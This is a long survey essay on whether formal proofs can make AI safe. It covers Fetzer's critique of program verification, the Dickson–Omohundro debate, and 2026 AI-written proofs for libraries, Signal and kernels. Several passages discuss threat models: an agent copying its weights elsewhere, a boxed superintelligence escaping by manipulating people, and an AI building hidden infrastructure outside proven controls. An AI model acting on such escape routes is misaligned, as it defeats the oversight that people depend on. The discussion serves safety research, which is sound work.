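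Even within software, Dougherty is most confident about pure functions, which take an input, return a result and do nothing else. A formula can state everything required of a sorting function, but no formula states what makes a good medical opinion, a sound business plan or an honest essay. Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness, deception and manipulation from their method because these depend on the meaning of what the AI writes. Von Hippel's letter *Proofs, Not Prayers* gives the example of a model that teaches someone to make a chemical weapon, which a proof about code would not prevent.

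Even when a task has no specification, a formula can express some limits on how an agent does it. Suppose an agent writes a report on a company's accounts. Nobody can prove that the report is good, but Moon and Varshney's method could show that the agent's framework read only the files in one folder and called only approved tools. Those limits prevent many kinds of damage, including some of the most serious, such as the agent copying its own weights to another computer. The report could still mislead its reader.

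Von Hippel concedes that if a misaligned superintelligence is in a box and you can't tell what it is using to get out, it is probably using you. Confinement therefore provides more safety when the danger lies in actions that software can block than when it lies in people acting on what an AI tells them. Blocking actions helps a great deal with an agent that has access to a company's servers, but very little with an AI that only gives advice.

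Even where a specification is possible, Von Hippel calls writing it "exceedingly difficult, even for experts" and doubts that the approach can work without much better tools for the task. He also expects companies to resist paying for proofs, since a model without them is cheaper to run. When a reader suggested that the same tools could make a misaligned AI a better programmer, he shared the worry. But he guessed that AI would surpass people at programming within two years anyway, and thought it better to have some means of control by then.

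## The case that proofs describe models, not the world

The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program verification* (1988) that a proof about a program can't guarantee how the machine running it will behave, although both the layered approach and the more ambitious proposals treat it as some kind of guarantee. In his view, people can establish an algorithm's properties by deduction, as they do for triangles, because an algorithm is a logical structure, but a program running on a computer is a physical cause, and only experience can show its effects. He concluded that verification, as a completely reliable way to guarantee a program's performance, is "not even a theoretical possibility".

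Suppose the speed limiter runs on a chip with a fault in the memory cell that holds y, so that the bit worth 128 is stuck at 1. When the program writes 100, the cell holds 228. Hoare's assignment rule fails for that cell, so the theorem doesn't apply to this chip, and reasoning about the program's text would not reveal the fault.

### A conditional prediction

In *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter to the journal, Ardis, Basili and eight other computer scientists (1989) denounced Fetzer's article and accused him of attacking a straw man. They said researchers had never claimed that a proof gives an absolute guarantee about hardware. Fetzer replied that Hoare and Dijkstra had claimed exactly that. In 1969 Hoare had called programming "an exact science", arguing that people can in principle work out the consequences of running a program from its text alone.

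The logician Jon Barwise, who thought both sides had a point, answered Fetzer in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989). Every use of mathematics on the physical world faces the same difficulty, he argued, and applied mathematics works anyway. An astronomer who predicts an eclipse proves something about a mathematical model of the sun, the earth and the moon, and the prediction comes true if the model fits closely enough. The limiter's proof has the same form:

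if the machine behaves as the machine model describes, then y ≤ 100

Mathematics can prove that if a model is accurate, a program will behave as specified, but people need evidence that the model is accurate. Barwise used the term "Fallacy of Identification" for forgetting the difference between a model and the thing it represents, and he thought verification researchers sometimes committed it. He also thought computers were easier to model than most things because people build them and know how they work.

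Hoare may not have committed the fallacy himself. The mathematician Richard Dudley pointed out that Barwise had quoted the "exact science" passage without the words "in any given environment". Barwise replied that the missing words did not settle the question, because computer scientists use "environment" both for a machine's physical surroundings and for a mathematical object that represents them.

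Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, responds to Fetzer in a similar way in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (2025). He points out that Newton's laws are accurate enough to land people on the moon, although they fail for electrons. Paulson thinks Fetzer's argument works only against someone who believes that proof makes testing unnecessary, and seL4's developers don't believe that. They still test the code that their proof assumes is correct, the kernel's speed, and whether its interface is the one they intended.

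Testing can't replace proof either, because a program can pass many tests and still fail on an untested input. An experienced driver can take a car out for a few minutes and predict how it will handle a steep hill, but Paulson compares a computer to a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it.

Fetzer ended up close to his critics. In *Some Issues Lying Beneath a Recent Exchange of Views* (1990), a message to an online discussion group, he wrote that proofs give relative, inconclusive evidence about performance and should be one method among several. He would rely on proof alone for a Nintendo game, but not for a radiation therapy machine. Charles Martin, his opponent in the exchange, disagreed with almost none of this. Fetzer's final position is much like Dougherty's.

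*Fetzer* (Ladkin 2019) gives a counterexample to the 1988 claim, taken literally. If the specification is a formula that is always true, every program meets it, whatever the hardware does. But the counterexample doesn't help anyone who wants a useful guarantee, because such a specification forbids nothing, and a broken machine can violate any specification that forbids something.

### The filter that was missing

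Ralph Johnson, another participant in the 1990 discussion, defended proof with the case of a medical machine that had killed patients. He had heard that an operator typed too large a number and the machine emitted too much radiation. He proposed adding a test to the one subroutine that turned on the power, so that it would never send a power setting above a fixed limit. This test is like the speed limiter and would be just as easy to prove correct.

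Nancy Leveson, one of the ten who had signed the letter against Fetzer, corrected him. She was an expert witness in two lawsuits about the machine, the Therac-25. Because of bad programming, it had released the correct radiation without the filter that should have reduced the amount reaching the patient. The machine would have passed Johnson's test, and the patients would still have died. A proof could have helped only if its specification had included the filter's position.

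Barwise expected most of the difficulty to lie in modelling a program's surroundings. Many of the bugs that reach users, he wrote, come from a failure to anticipate how people will use a program or where it will run. A proof that a whole system does its job needs a model of those surroundings, including what the users believe and want and how well they can use a mouse. He called modelling a computer or the solar system "a piece of cake" by comparison. He drew on Brian Cantwell Smith, who had argued that people could not sleep more easily even if every new system were proved correct, because designers build each system on a model of the problem. Ladkin, who quotes Smith, thinks this counts only against relying on verification alone.

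### Bridges, drones and the laws of physics

Plans for provably safe AI cover both Barwise's easy case, the computer, and his hard case, everything around it. In 2024 Andrew Dickson listed five limitations that he expected such plans to face in the near term, and Omohundro replied in the discussion that followed.

Dickson first argues that proofs about physical behaviour will at best cover rough approximations over short periods. Engineers already model bridges and drones, but they treat the results as estimates of how likely a bridge is to fail or a drone to crash. Nobody sells a drone with a proof that it can't crash, and Dickson takes this as a sign that such a proof isn't practical, since it would be worth a great deal of money. Proofs about moving machines do exist, but they assume equations for the machines' motion, which he would call approximations.

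Dickson also describes the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a verification tool to rule out faults in the landing software, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk to software. If proofs removed all the software risk, a mission with a 50% chance of failing would still have a 40% chance.

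Omohundro replied that people do have a complete theory of everyday physics. He cited the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together account for everything in ordinary experience, at energies up to about ten billion times that of a chemical bond. Engineers use simpler models of fluids, solids and circuits, which experiments and theory connect to the fundamental laws. Researchers have begun to write such models in Lean.

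This answers Dickson's claim that physics has no complete set of rules, but he also needs rules that people can calculate with. Two other participants argued about whether fundamental laws are enough to predict how water freezes. One doubted that somebody who knew only quantum field theory, and had never seen ice, could predict in detail how water freezes under pressure. Physicists choose their approximations with the help of experiments on the thing itself. The other replied that a computer with unlimited power, given only the fundamental laws, would calculate the right freezing point. Both can be right, but a proof about a drone has to be computed on a real machine with limited power.

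Dickson overstates the advocates' position when he says that they want failure rates of zero. Tegmark and Omohundro do describe some things as provably impossible, but Dalrymple and colleagues ask only for an upper limit on the probability of harm. Such a limit can still depend on an engineer's estimate. The proof that the carriage injures someone at most once in 10,000 trips depends on how often the sensor misses a hand, which somebody has to measure.

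### Viruses and bodies

Dickson uses the DNA synthesizer as his main example of the next two limitations, that the worst threats are too complex to model and that nobody can collect the starting data a model would need. He argues that predicting precisely what a new virus would do would require simulating years of its interaction with a human body. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, specially simplified cell with two billion atoms, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

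A simulation also needs data on where everything is at the start. In 2024 Google researchers published a map of a fragment of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, which took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate a whole brain would need more than a billion terabytes, and the map would still contain errors that people have to correct by hand. Better physics wouldn't supply this data, because physical laws describe how a body changes, not what state it is in.

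Omohundro's main reply was that engineers should design systems whose safety can be proved, just as programmers avoid the halting problem by writing programs that are easy to reason about. This works where people control the design. The owner of the workshop, for example, could put the rail inside a locked cage, and the proof would then need a model of the cage instead of a model of careless workers. The approach fails for the effects of a virus on the human body, because nobody can redesign the body to make those effects easier to prove.

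People can choose a rule that is easier to check. One reader complained that Dickson had attacked a harder task than the one Tegmark and Omohundro proposed, since their example was a synthesizer that can't make certain pathogens. Checking that rule requires comparing sequences, not simulating a body. The rule is useful, but an unlisted virus would pass it, and a capable AI might design one. Dickson's objection therefore fails when the rule is a list, but Omohundro's reply doesn't answer it when the rule is "harmless to people".

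Dickson asks how anyone could prove that a chatbot's answer won't spread misinformation, when the developer can't know whether the reader will post it online, put it in a speech or email it to a stranger. A genuine photograph can also mislead if someone presents it out of context.

### Protecting the target instead

Even a world made only of software can be too large to model. A commenter who favours proof-carrying code gave the example of a program that sends ordinary requests to a database server on the internet and triggers an unknown bug. Proving the program harmless would require a formula that covers every such bug in every system the program can reach.

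Omohundro's plan avoids the problem of modelling people by proving things about the target of an attack. When asked whether he hoped to prove that something like a human brain would always act safely, he said he wanted to secure infrastructure against AI attacks, including software, cryptography and the hardware that AI runs on. A proof about the database server needs only a model of the server, and it covers every request from any program. This goal is more achievable than the one Dickson criticizes, but Omohundro also included social mechanisms that resist manipulation, which would require modelling people again.

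Another commenter pointed out that an AI could also get around it by building its own infrastructure in a hidden place. Omohundro called this problem potentially huge. His long-term designs require every AI to operate under a single proven infrastructure, and he expects the years before that to be the most dangerous.

### What AI has sped up since

As his fourth limitation, Dickson predicted that major help from AI against serious AI threats would come only from superintelligence, if at all. He granted that AI would probably help with proving theorems, but he thought the hard parts were the models and the specifications. Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems as well as a human PhD by 2026.

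Omohundro's experts were right about proving and, if anything, too cautious. AI has since proved the Riemann hypothesis and, in 102 days, written nearly all of a proof about a complete kernel. So Dickson was too pessimistic about threats to software, because major help has come for the libraries and kernels that an attacker would target.

His reason has held up better than his forecast. In the xv6 project, people still chose the abstractions, and only tests on other implementations revealed where the machine model was wrong. Dickson had also argued that AGI would only add more expert labour to fields where experts had already spent millions of hours. More labour turned out to help enormously with proofs, because a checker rejects every wrong attempt with very little compute and an AI can try again. The only comparable check on a model of a virus is an experiment, which takes laboratory time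 no matter how many AI systems are available.

### Which machine the proof is about

Dickson's fifth limitation is that proofs about machines won't be as easy to check as mathematical proofs, which anyone with a computer can recheck. The owner of a DNA synthesizer with a valid proof would still have to know that the synthesizer on the bench matches the one described in the proof, with the same circuits, no manufacturing defects and no back door. Someone who uses a chatbot on a company's servers has no way to inspect those servers. Dickson therefore expects such proofs to need continuous inspection, which AI companies would resist and which would create security risks of its own.

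Proofs about compiled code have made it much easier for people to check that the software they run is the software the proof covers. The xv6 theorem is about one particular file, so a user can compare the installed copy with it byte for byte. Users can't check hardware this way. Omohundro hopes for networks of sensors that provably transmit nothing unless they detect a specified situation. He thought these might persuade rival powers to accept monitoring under treaties against hidden AIs, though he said he didn't yet understand the dynamics very well. The same sensors could monitor a company's machines without revealing its secrets, but somebody would have to inspect the sensors, which are hardware too.

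### Moving the problem

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintained Hypothesis, a tool with about a million users that checks Python programs on randomly chosen inputs. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he distinguishes four levels: the properties that should always hold, the specification of what the system does, the implementation, and reality. For the carriage, these would be a rule such as "never faster than 100", a full description of the controller's behaviour, the code, and a carriage on a rail. Something can go wrong at every step between them. Hypothesis checks code directly against properties, without a specification, and does not cover the step from code to reality.

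He thinks a world model only moves the problem, since its advocates now have to convince people that the model matches the world. He would rather they listed what might go wrong and argued about that directly. He said that proving a DNA sequence is safe for humans would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since scientists don't yet know what much of the RNA in the human body does.

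Whether moving the problem helps depends on where it ends up. The definitions behind the xv6 theorem run to about 25,600 lines, longer than the kernel, so a reader who cared only about xv6 might do better to read the kernel. But most of those lines come from the official description of RISC-V, which applies to every program on that kind of processor and which many people have reason to check. Each new proof about such a program can rely on the same description. No comparable description of the human body exists, so moving the problem there replaces a hard question about one sequence with a harder question about biology.

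Hatfield-Dodds also considers proofs about neural networks hopeless. He says a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for the tools, and treating its floating-point numbers as real numbers makes the conclusions irrelevant. He likes the idea of using AI to write verified software, but not as a replacement for general AI, because he expects machine learning to remain better at some tasks. He also doubts that an AI tool would remain only a tool, since anyone can turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action to take next and carrying out the answer. A proof-checking gate like the one Moon and Varshney built would still apply to that agent if whoever wrote the loop installed one. Despite the title of his talk, he wants verification to be among the approaches to AI safety.

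### When proofs are common

By November 2026, proofs were no longer scarce. Alperen Keles reports in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026) that Claude wrote a billion lines of Rocq for a single project. He argues that this makes the remaining parts more worrying. Nobody needs to review a proof, but somebody has to review the definitions, the machine model and the prover, and a mistake in any of them can invalidate a claim about every possible input. A bug report is much easier to judge, because the reader can run the program and watch it fail. A long list of passed tests, however, is no easier to interpret than a theorem.

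Readers used to be able to judge a verified compiler or kernel indirectly, because researchers had put years of work and their reputations behind it, and other people reviewed it and built on it. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of software in the world by ten and the amount of "formally verified" software by perhaps a thousand, which is far more than those reviewers can examine. In 1979 De Millo, Lipton and Perlis objected that proofs of programs were too long and boring for anyone to check, so they would never get the scrutiny that mathematicians give each other's work. Proof checkers have largely answered that objection for the proofs, but Keles complains that it now applies to the definitions.

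He approves of proofs about compiled code, because one model of the processor can replace a separate model of every programming language. But the descriptions of the processor and of how Linux runs a program must still be validated. He also wants people to name the properties they have proved and everything they trust, instead of calling software "formally verified". Anthropic did this for its library proofs. This makes a claim easier to assess, but the reader still has to know enough to notice what is missing from the list.

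Keles remains very optimistic about verifying the parts of software that resemble a car's engine, such as a database, where engineers can specify correct behaviour. He compares the user interface to the car's seat, which has design guidelines and draws customer opinions, but has no formula that defines a correct one. He thinks trying to verify such software as a whole is hopeless.

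## Can AI write proofs at the scale required?

A few years before Keles complained that there were too many proofs to scrutinize, advocates of provable safety, defenders of layered safeguards and sceptics all accepted that proof took too much work for ordinary software. The seL4 team had spent at least 11 person-years verifying 8,700 lines of C, or about 800 lines per person per year, and a web browser has tens of millions of lines.

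The broadest evidence that AI has changed this comes from work on 123 open-source libraries that Anthropic published in October 2026 with Theorem, a formal verification company. Each library needed a specification for the proofs, and Anthropic and Theorem took these specifications from existing tests.

### How a fuzz test becomes a theorem

Fuzzing means running a program on a huge number of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. A programmer writes a short piece of code, called an entry point, that passes each input to the library. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs such tests on open-source software. An entry point for a compression library might look like this:

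```
test(data):
  packed := compress(data)
  result := decompress(packed)
  assert result = data
```

The fuzzer calls `test` with one value of `data` after another. If the program crashes or the assertion fails, the fuzzer saves the input that caused it.

Anthropic and Theorem kept the entry points and replaced the fuzzer's choice of inputs with "for every". Their model Claude turned each test into a claim of roughly this form:

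for every input d under 64 MB, the compiled test, run on d in the machine model, exits normally

A failed assertion counts as an abnormal exit, so in the example the theorem implies that compressing and then decompressing any file under 64 MB returns the original. The number of such files has more than 150 million digits, so no fuzzer could test a noticeable fraction of them.

How much the theorem guarantees depends on the test. If the entry point only called `decompress(data)`, a library that always returned an empty file would satisfy the theorem.

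With this approach, specifications took little work because programmers had already written the tests. Someone still had to define what it means for a compiled program to start, read its input and exit under Linux, but all the libraries can share one definition.

### What Claude proved and found

Claude proved such theorems for 239 entry points. EconoTimes reports that the work took a few weeks. Reports of the proofs' total length differ, but Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, puts it at 180 million lines. That is about 1.5 million lines per library, nearly as many as in the whole xv6 development.

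A false claim has no proof, so a stubborn failure to prove one can lead to a bug. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden errors in software") reports that the project found hundreds, including these:

- In one decompression routine, a counter could fall below its minimum, which could make the program write outside its own memory.
- An image decoder failed only on an input of about 64 MB, and only when the program had more than 2 GB of memory.
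- One program could read outside its memory after a particular sequence of operations on open files.
- libexpat, a popular library for reading XML files, had a vulnerability.

Fuzzers mostly try small inputs because they can run many more of them in the same time, so they are likely to miss a bug like the image decoder's.

Claude patched bugs that it found, and its later proofs about a patched library apply only to the patched version. Anyone still running the old version still has the bug. The figure of 239 includes only successes. Anthropic is publishing the specifications of targets that Claude could not prove, along with many of the proofs and the trusted components, and has invited others to check them.

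The project's 15 named contributors include Zeldovich, who co-wrote the xv6 proof, and Gross, who led the proofs about tiny transformers. A team without their experience might need much longer.

The theorems cover programs with a single thread, which do one thing at a time, and a fixed amount of memory. The programs are also statically linked, so each is a single file containing all the library code it needs. Most programs on a real computer instead load shared libraries when they start, a step the proofs don't model. Anthropic acknowledges that the proofs also apply only to RISC-V, whereas most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors. Fixing a library's source code helps users on every type of processor, but the theorem doesn't carry over because a compiler produces different instructions for each.

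### The same method on x86

Zellic, a security company working with a partner called V12, presents a Lean proof about a complete x86 program in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026). The program uses glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems, whereas Anthropic's programs used a simpler one called musl.

One example of the difference is `strcmp`, a function that compares two pieces of text. The musl version, compiled for RISC-V, has 14 instructions, including 4 jumps. For speed, glibc contains several versions and picks one to suit the processor. The one it picked on Zellic's test machine has 316 instructions and 45 jumps. Even a very simple program that uses glibc calls `strcmp`, because glibc uses it while starting up. According to Leip, before its own code begins, a plain C program with glibc on x86 executes about ten times as many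 distinct instructions as one with musl on RISC-V.

The proof covers the program's execution from the moment Linux starts it until it exits, including memory allocation, input and output. Under the theorem, every run that reaches the program's main function ends in a specified way. A run may crash or get stuck while glibc is starting up, but the theorem restricts what the program could print in that case. The proof assumes that the processor is the exact model in Zellic's test machine, that requests to Linux for memory always succeed, and that nothing outside interferes with the program. On another x86 chip, glibc might pick a different `strcmp`, and the theorem would not apply.

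Zellic started in mid-September 2026 and published at the end of October, so such proofs are possible for x86. But Zellic's work covers only one program, so it isn't evidence of scale in the way the 239 entry points are. Its model also leaves out shared libraries and multiple threads.

### Signal

A library can exit normally after sending every secret key to an attacker. A security proof has to rule that out. Until 2026, researchers had proved security mainly for mathematical descriptions of protocols or for software written with proof in mind.

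In November 2026 Google DeepMind published a proof about libsignal, the library that handles encryption in the messaging app Signal. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, describe it as the first to connect a protocol's security guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation. It concerns the library's ARM machine code and establishes four properties:

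- **Handshake secrecy:** an attacker can't learn the key that two people's phones agree on when a conversation starts.
- **Authentication:** an attacker can't impersonate either of them.
- **Forward secrecy:** someone who steals a phone's current keys can't use them to decrypt earlier messages.
- **Post-compromise security:** after such a theft, the conversation becomes secret again once the phones have exchanged fresh keys.

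The proof of Signal's encryption protocol has about 6.5 million lines of Lean. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, 1.2 million lines concern the mathematics of the protocol, and 5.3 million show that the machine code carries out the protocol.

One AI agent wrote the specifications with guidance from people. Other agents then wrote the proofs on their own, and the system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel checked it against the approved specification. An agent that couldn't prove a claim therefore couldn't replace it with an easier one.

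Tegmark's project to verify Signal has a similar aim. Lean FRO (2026), which develops Lean and is a partner in the project, describes it in slides from June as a "moonshot" that covers both the protocol and the Rust code that implements it. DeepMind's team published its closely related result five months later, working from the machine code instead.

### How quickly this changed

*A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) tested AI models on writing programs, with proofs, from formal specifications. The best single model, GPT-5, solved 38% of 4,006 tasks in Lean. On other tasks, the best score was 76% in Dafny and 31% in Verus. Adding an English description of the task didn't raise the best score in Dafny or Verus.

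An older test called DafnyBench is easier, because it supplies a working program and asks the model only to restore missing invariants and other hints. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that the best score rose from about 68% in the original study to about 89% when researchers repeated the test with newer models. About 96% of the problems were solved by at least one of the newer models. DafnyBench therefore can't reveal much further progress, and it never measured whether a model could prove anything about a large code base.

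In 2025 models did best in Dafny, but the large proofs of 2026 are in Rocq and Lean. AI can now write the small steps that Dafny leaves to its solver, so people who want a small trusted checker to verify their proofs no longer have to do years of extra work.

Kleppmann (2025) had explained in *Prediction* that AI might do especially well at writing proofs because a proof checker rejects a wrong proof and the model can try again, whereas a language model's mistakes are dangerous in most kinds of work. Retries may also explain why large projects soon went so far beyond what the benchmarks suggested, since a benchmark limits each model's attempts, while a project can leave hundreds of agents retrying for weeks.

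### Writing, checking and maintaining a proof

Estimates of how much cheaper proofs have become usually refer to writing them. Inc. Russia reports that a university researcher and her colleagues built an AI tool that completed a verification project for Signal in half a day for under $500, after three specialists had needed five months. The figures match those in *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026), which warns against comparing the two durations directly. Its agent worked for 11.4 hours, but only after people had written the contracts, divided the work into targets and chosen the order in which to prove them. The five months were calendar time, not hours of work. The researchers still expect a large saving in human effort, though they didn't measure it.

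The effort and cost also depend on the property being proved. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote in SPARK, a version of the language Ada designed for proof. Two encryption schemes meant to resist quantum computers and a prototype of SSH, the remote-login program in Dougherty's example, together took about 16 hours of human supervision and €150 of AI use. But the proofs for these programs rule out only errors such as overflow and reading outside an array. They don't establish that the programs compute the right result, let alone that SSH keeps intruders out.

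Checking a proof takes much less work than writing one, as it did for Necula and Lee's packet filters. The kernel of Lean or Rocq goes through each step once, and several computers can split the steps between them. People have to read only the trusted part. For Signal, that is about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of ARM instructions, one for every 250 lines of proof, but it would still fill some 500 printed pages. Leip points out that a processor has to be described only once and many proofs can share the description, so the reading per program should fall as the number of proofs grows.

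Maintenance is the least certain part of the effort a proof requires. A proof can fail after the prover is updated, even if the code hasn't changed. In *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, Ochem (2026), the chief product officer of AdaCore, describes some memory-copying routines he had proved in SPARK seven years earlier. He had no doubt that the code was still correct, but the latest prover could no longer establish it. A SPARK file, like a Dafny file, contains hints rather than a complete proof, so each check repeats the solver's search, and a new version of the solver may search differently. Ochem expected the repair to take several days and put it off for years, until he gave it to an AI agent.

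Changes to the code cause more trouble, especially for proofs about machine code. Agents had to repair the xv6 proof after updates to the kernel, and a new compiler version can break such a proof even if the source code stays the same. A library released monthly for RISC-V, x86 and ARM processors would need 36 repaired proofs a year, each of which might be over a million lines long. The work on xv6 suggests that AI can do this, but xv6 is a small program, and two experts were watching the work closely. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* calls it "a pressing open question" whether AI-written proofs can be maintained as a library evolves.

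Slow maintenance can discourage updates to verified software. Inc. Russia reports that Apple, which has verified a cryptographic library, is cautious about updating it because the audits take so long. A proof that delays a security fix can leave users worse off.

One way to reduce the work is to avoid using a compiler. Verified Garbage (2026) is an experimental cryptographic library that language models wrote directly in assembly code for six types of processor, with proofs in Lean. Assembly code doesn't change when a new compiler comes out, so its proofs should need repair only when someone edits the code or the specification. The proofs also help the developers make the code faster, because they can accept optimizations that nobody could safely review by eye. This approach suits cryptography, whose algorithms rarely change, better than an office program that changes every week.

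### What a cheaper proof leaves undone

When AI can write proofs easily, the harder part is knowing what to prove. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026), Anthropic asked Claude Mythos 5 to find 21 known bugs in four libraries by writing informal correctness proofs, which no machine checks. The model found all 21 when the researchers stated the rule the code was supposed to obey, but only 8 when it had to work out the rule from the source code.

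Some of these bugs may have been in the model's training data, but it could have remembered them in either setting, so memory doesn't easily explain the difference. Models are also getting better at inferring the rules. When reviewing the code without any stated rule, Mythos 5 found 11 of the bugs, and the later Mythos 5.2 found 15. In separate testing, Anthropic's researchers found previously unknown flaws in software that people rely on for security, including the Linux eBPF verifier.

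Tegmark and Omohundro needed AI to prove useful properties of programs that people depend on, at an acceptable price. AI can now do this for cryptographic libraries and small kernels, but nobody has yet done it for a program the size of a browser, with many threads and daily changes. Dougherty's plan benefits most, because the software around an AI agent is mostly of the kind that AI can already verify. The sceptics' objection about cost no longer holds, but their main objection was about the model and the specification, and 180 million lines of proof about a simulated RISC-V computer don't make a model of a virus more accurate. If a DNA synthesizer used one of the 123 libraries to read its orders, a theorem like Anthropic's could rule out a crash on a malformed file, but it would not stop the machine from making a pathogen ordered in a valid file.

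## How verified software has held up in testing and use

Researchers were looking for bugs in verified software long before AI made proofs easy to produce. One of the earliest large efforts included CompCert, a C compiler whose translation passes Leroy had proved correct.

### Random programs for C compilers

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. Each program ends by printing a number calculated from its variables. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers and compared the numbers printed. If one compiler's version printed a different number from the rest, that compiler was almost certainly wrong. The comparison works only if a program has a single correct result, so Csmith avoids the 191 kinds of behaviour that the C standard leaves undefined.

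"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" (2011) describes three years of testing that uncovered more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source compilers. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and compiled others incorrectly without warning.

Six of the mistranslations found in CompCert, a partly verified C compiler, came from its front end, which turns C text into the simpler language where the proof began. In one case a comparison that should have been true came out false because the compiler had treated signed numbers as unsigned. Nobody had proved anything about the front end, and partly in response CompCert's main developer extended the proof to cover such conversions.

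Two more bugs came from the proof's description of the PowerPC processor. One instruction has room for only a 16-bit number, but the description omitted this limit, so CompCert could generate an instruction that doesn't exist. The assembler, which runs after the compiler, rejected these instructions, so they never reached a finished program.

Csmith mainly tests the middle of a compiler, where the optimizations happen. It found bugs in that part of every other compiler tested, but none in that part of CompCert after about six CPU-years. This is strong evidence for the proof, although the tests covered only part of the language because Csmith's programs had no floating-point numbers, strings or recursion.

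### Servers that have to agree

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three systems that keep copies of the same data on several servers: IronFleet, verified in Dafny, and Verdi and Chapar, both verified in Rocq. The servers have to stay consistent even when messages arrive late, twice or never, and the protocols for this are notoriously hard to program. The researchers read the code and specifications, and ran the systems with a tool that imitated a bad network and a failing disk.

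"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" reports 16 bugs. Eleven were in or around the shim layer, the small amount of code that connects a verified program to the network and the disk. Two were in specifications and three in verification tools. The search lasted more than eight months and found no bugs in the protocols.

Most of the shim-layer bugs came from wrong assumptions about the underlying system. Verdi's code assumed that one read from the network returns a whole message, and the server crashed when a read returned only part of one. Verdi also deleted its old backup before it had finished writing the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data. Chapar's algorithm needs a network that never drops or repeats a message, but its developers used a protocol that can do both. IronFleet, which had the least unverified code, had no bugs of this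 type.

IronFleet's worst fault was in a build tool that read the verifier's messages. The tool stopped reading too early and missed a message that the prover had crashed. It then reported the program as verified and built it, even if the program asserted something false.

One crash in Verdi started in code generated from a verified function. The function calls itself once for each entry that a lagging server has missed, and with more than 500,000 missing entries it ran out of memory for those calls. The proof showed that the function returns the right list on a machine with unlimited memory. Keel, the certificate checker for Linux, avoids this kind of fault because its theorems include a limit on memory.

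For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used unverified systems. Of the 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems have many more features and users. But the verified systems did better on the protocols, the part programmers find hardest.

### Attackers who start inside

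The US defence research agency DARPA ran a more hostile test in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which began in 2012. Engineers rebuilt the software of several vehicles around verified components. On one of them, Boeing's unmanned helicopter Little Bird, seL4 kept the parts of the system separate. In 2015 a team of professional attackers who already controlled one part of the helicopter's computer spent six weeks trying to reach the rest and failed.

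Much of the helicopter's software was unverified, including the part the attackers started from. The test was therefore close to what Dougherty wants from proof, a small verified core that confines untrusted software.

### A compression library and the code beneath it

By 2026 AI agents could both write verified software and attack it. Ten agents had built lean-zip, a Lean version of the widely used compression library zlib. Its main theorem is that compressing any file under 1 GB and then decompressing it gives back the original.

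kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break it. The tester deleted the theorems and the documentation first, so that the attacking agent, a copy of Claude, wouldn't learn that the code was verified and give up early. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours alongside tools that detect memory errors, and wrote 48 hostile files by hand, modelled on old zlib vulnerabilities. In 105,823,818 runs it found no memory error in lean-zip's own code.

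It did find two faults elsewhere. One was in the Lean runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on for tasks such as reserving memory. A calculation of how much memory to reserve could overflow, causing the program to reserve far too little and write past the end of the buffer. Every version of Lean up to then had this fault. Lean (2026) released a fix in mid-April, which also makes similar overflows stop the program with an error.

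The other fault was in the part of lean-zip that opens ZIP archives. It used a size written in the file without checking it, and could try to allocate more memory than the computer had, which crashed the program. The ordinary `unzip` program checks the size first. lean-zip's agents had proved no theorems about this part.

The clean result for lean-zip's own code is only partly due to its theorems. Lean prevents ordinary programs from reading or writing outside their arrays, even when nobody has proved what they compute, and this also protected the unproved archive code. The published results also concern crashes and memory errors, while the main theorem is about getting the right file back.

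Will Wilson, who runs the testing company Antithesis, said that his firm had spent millions of dollars on formal verification and that its own tests then found more faults in the code. Inc. Russia, which reported this, doesn't specify where the faults were.

### FlashProve's two verifiers

A verified program can be too slow for everyday use, but it can serve as a reference to compare a faster, unverified program against. Anthropic did this in FlashProve, a research prototype it released on 2 November 2026 that lets a customer check which AI model produced a reply.

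The provider first publishes a short fingerprint of the model's weights. It then sends each reply with a cryptographic proof that the model with that fingerprint produced it. The proof is a block of data, about 19 MB here, rather than a list of logical steps like a proof in Lean, and nobody could realistically forge it without running the right model. Checking a proof takes about 17 seconds on a 24-thread processor. Making one takes 70 to 95 times as much graphics-processor time as processing the same text with ordinary software.

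Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* describes two programs for checking FlashProve's proofs. One is written in Lean and has a theorem showing that it accepts only statements the soundness theorem covers. It is slow, so customers are meant to use the other, written in C++. The two agreed on every test proof, but Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) notes that the C++ program has no formal guarantee.

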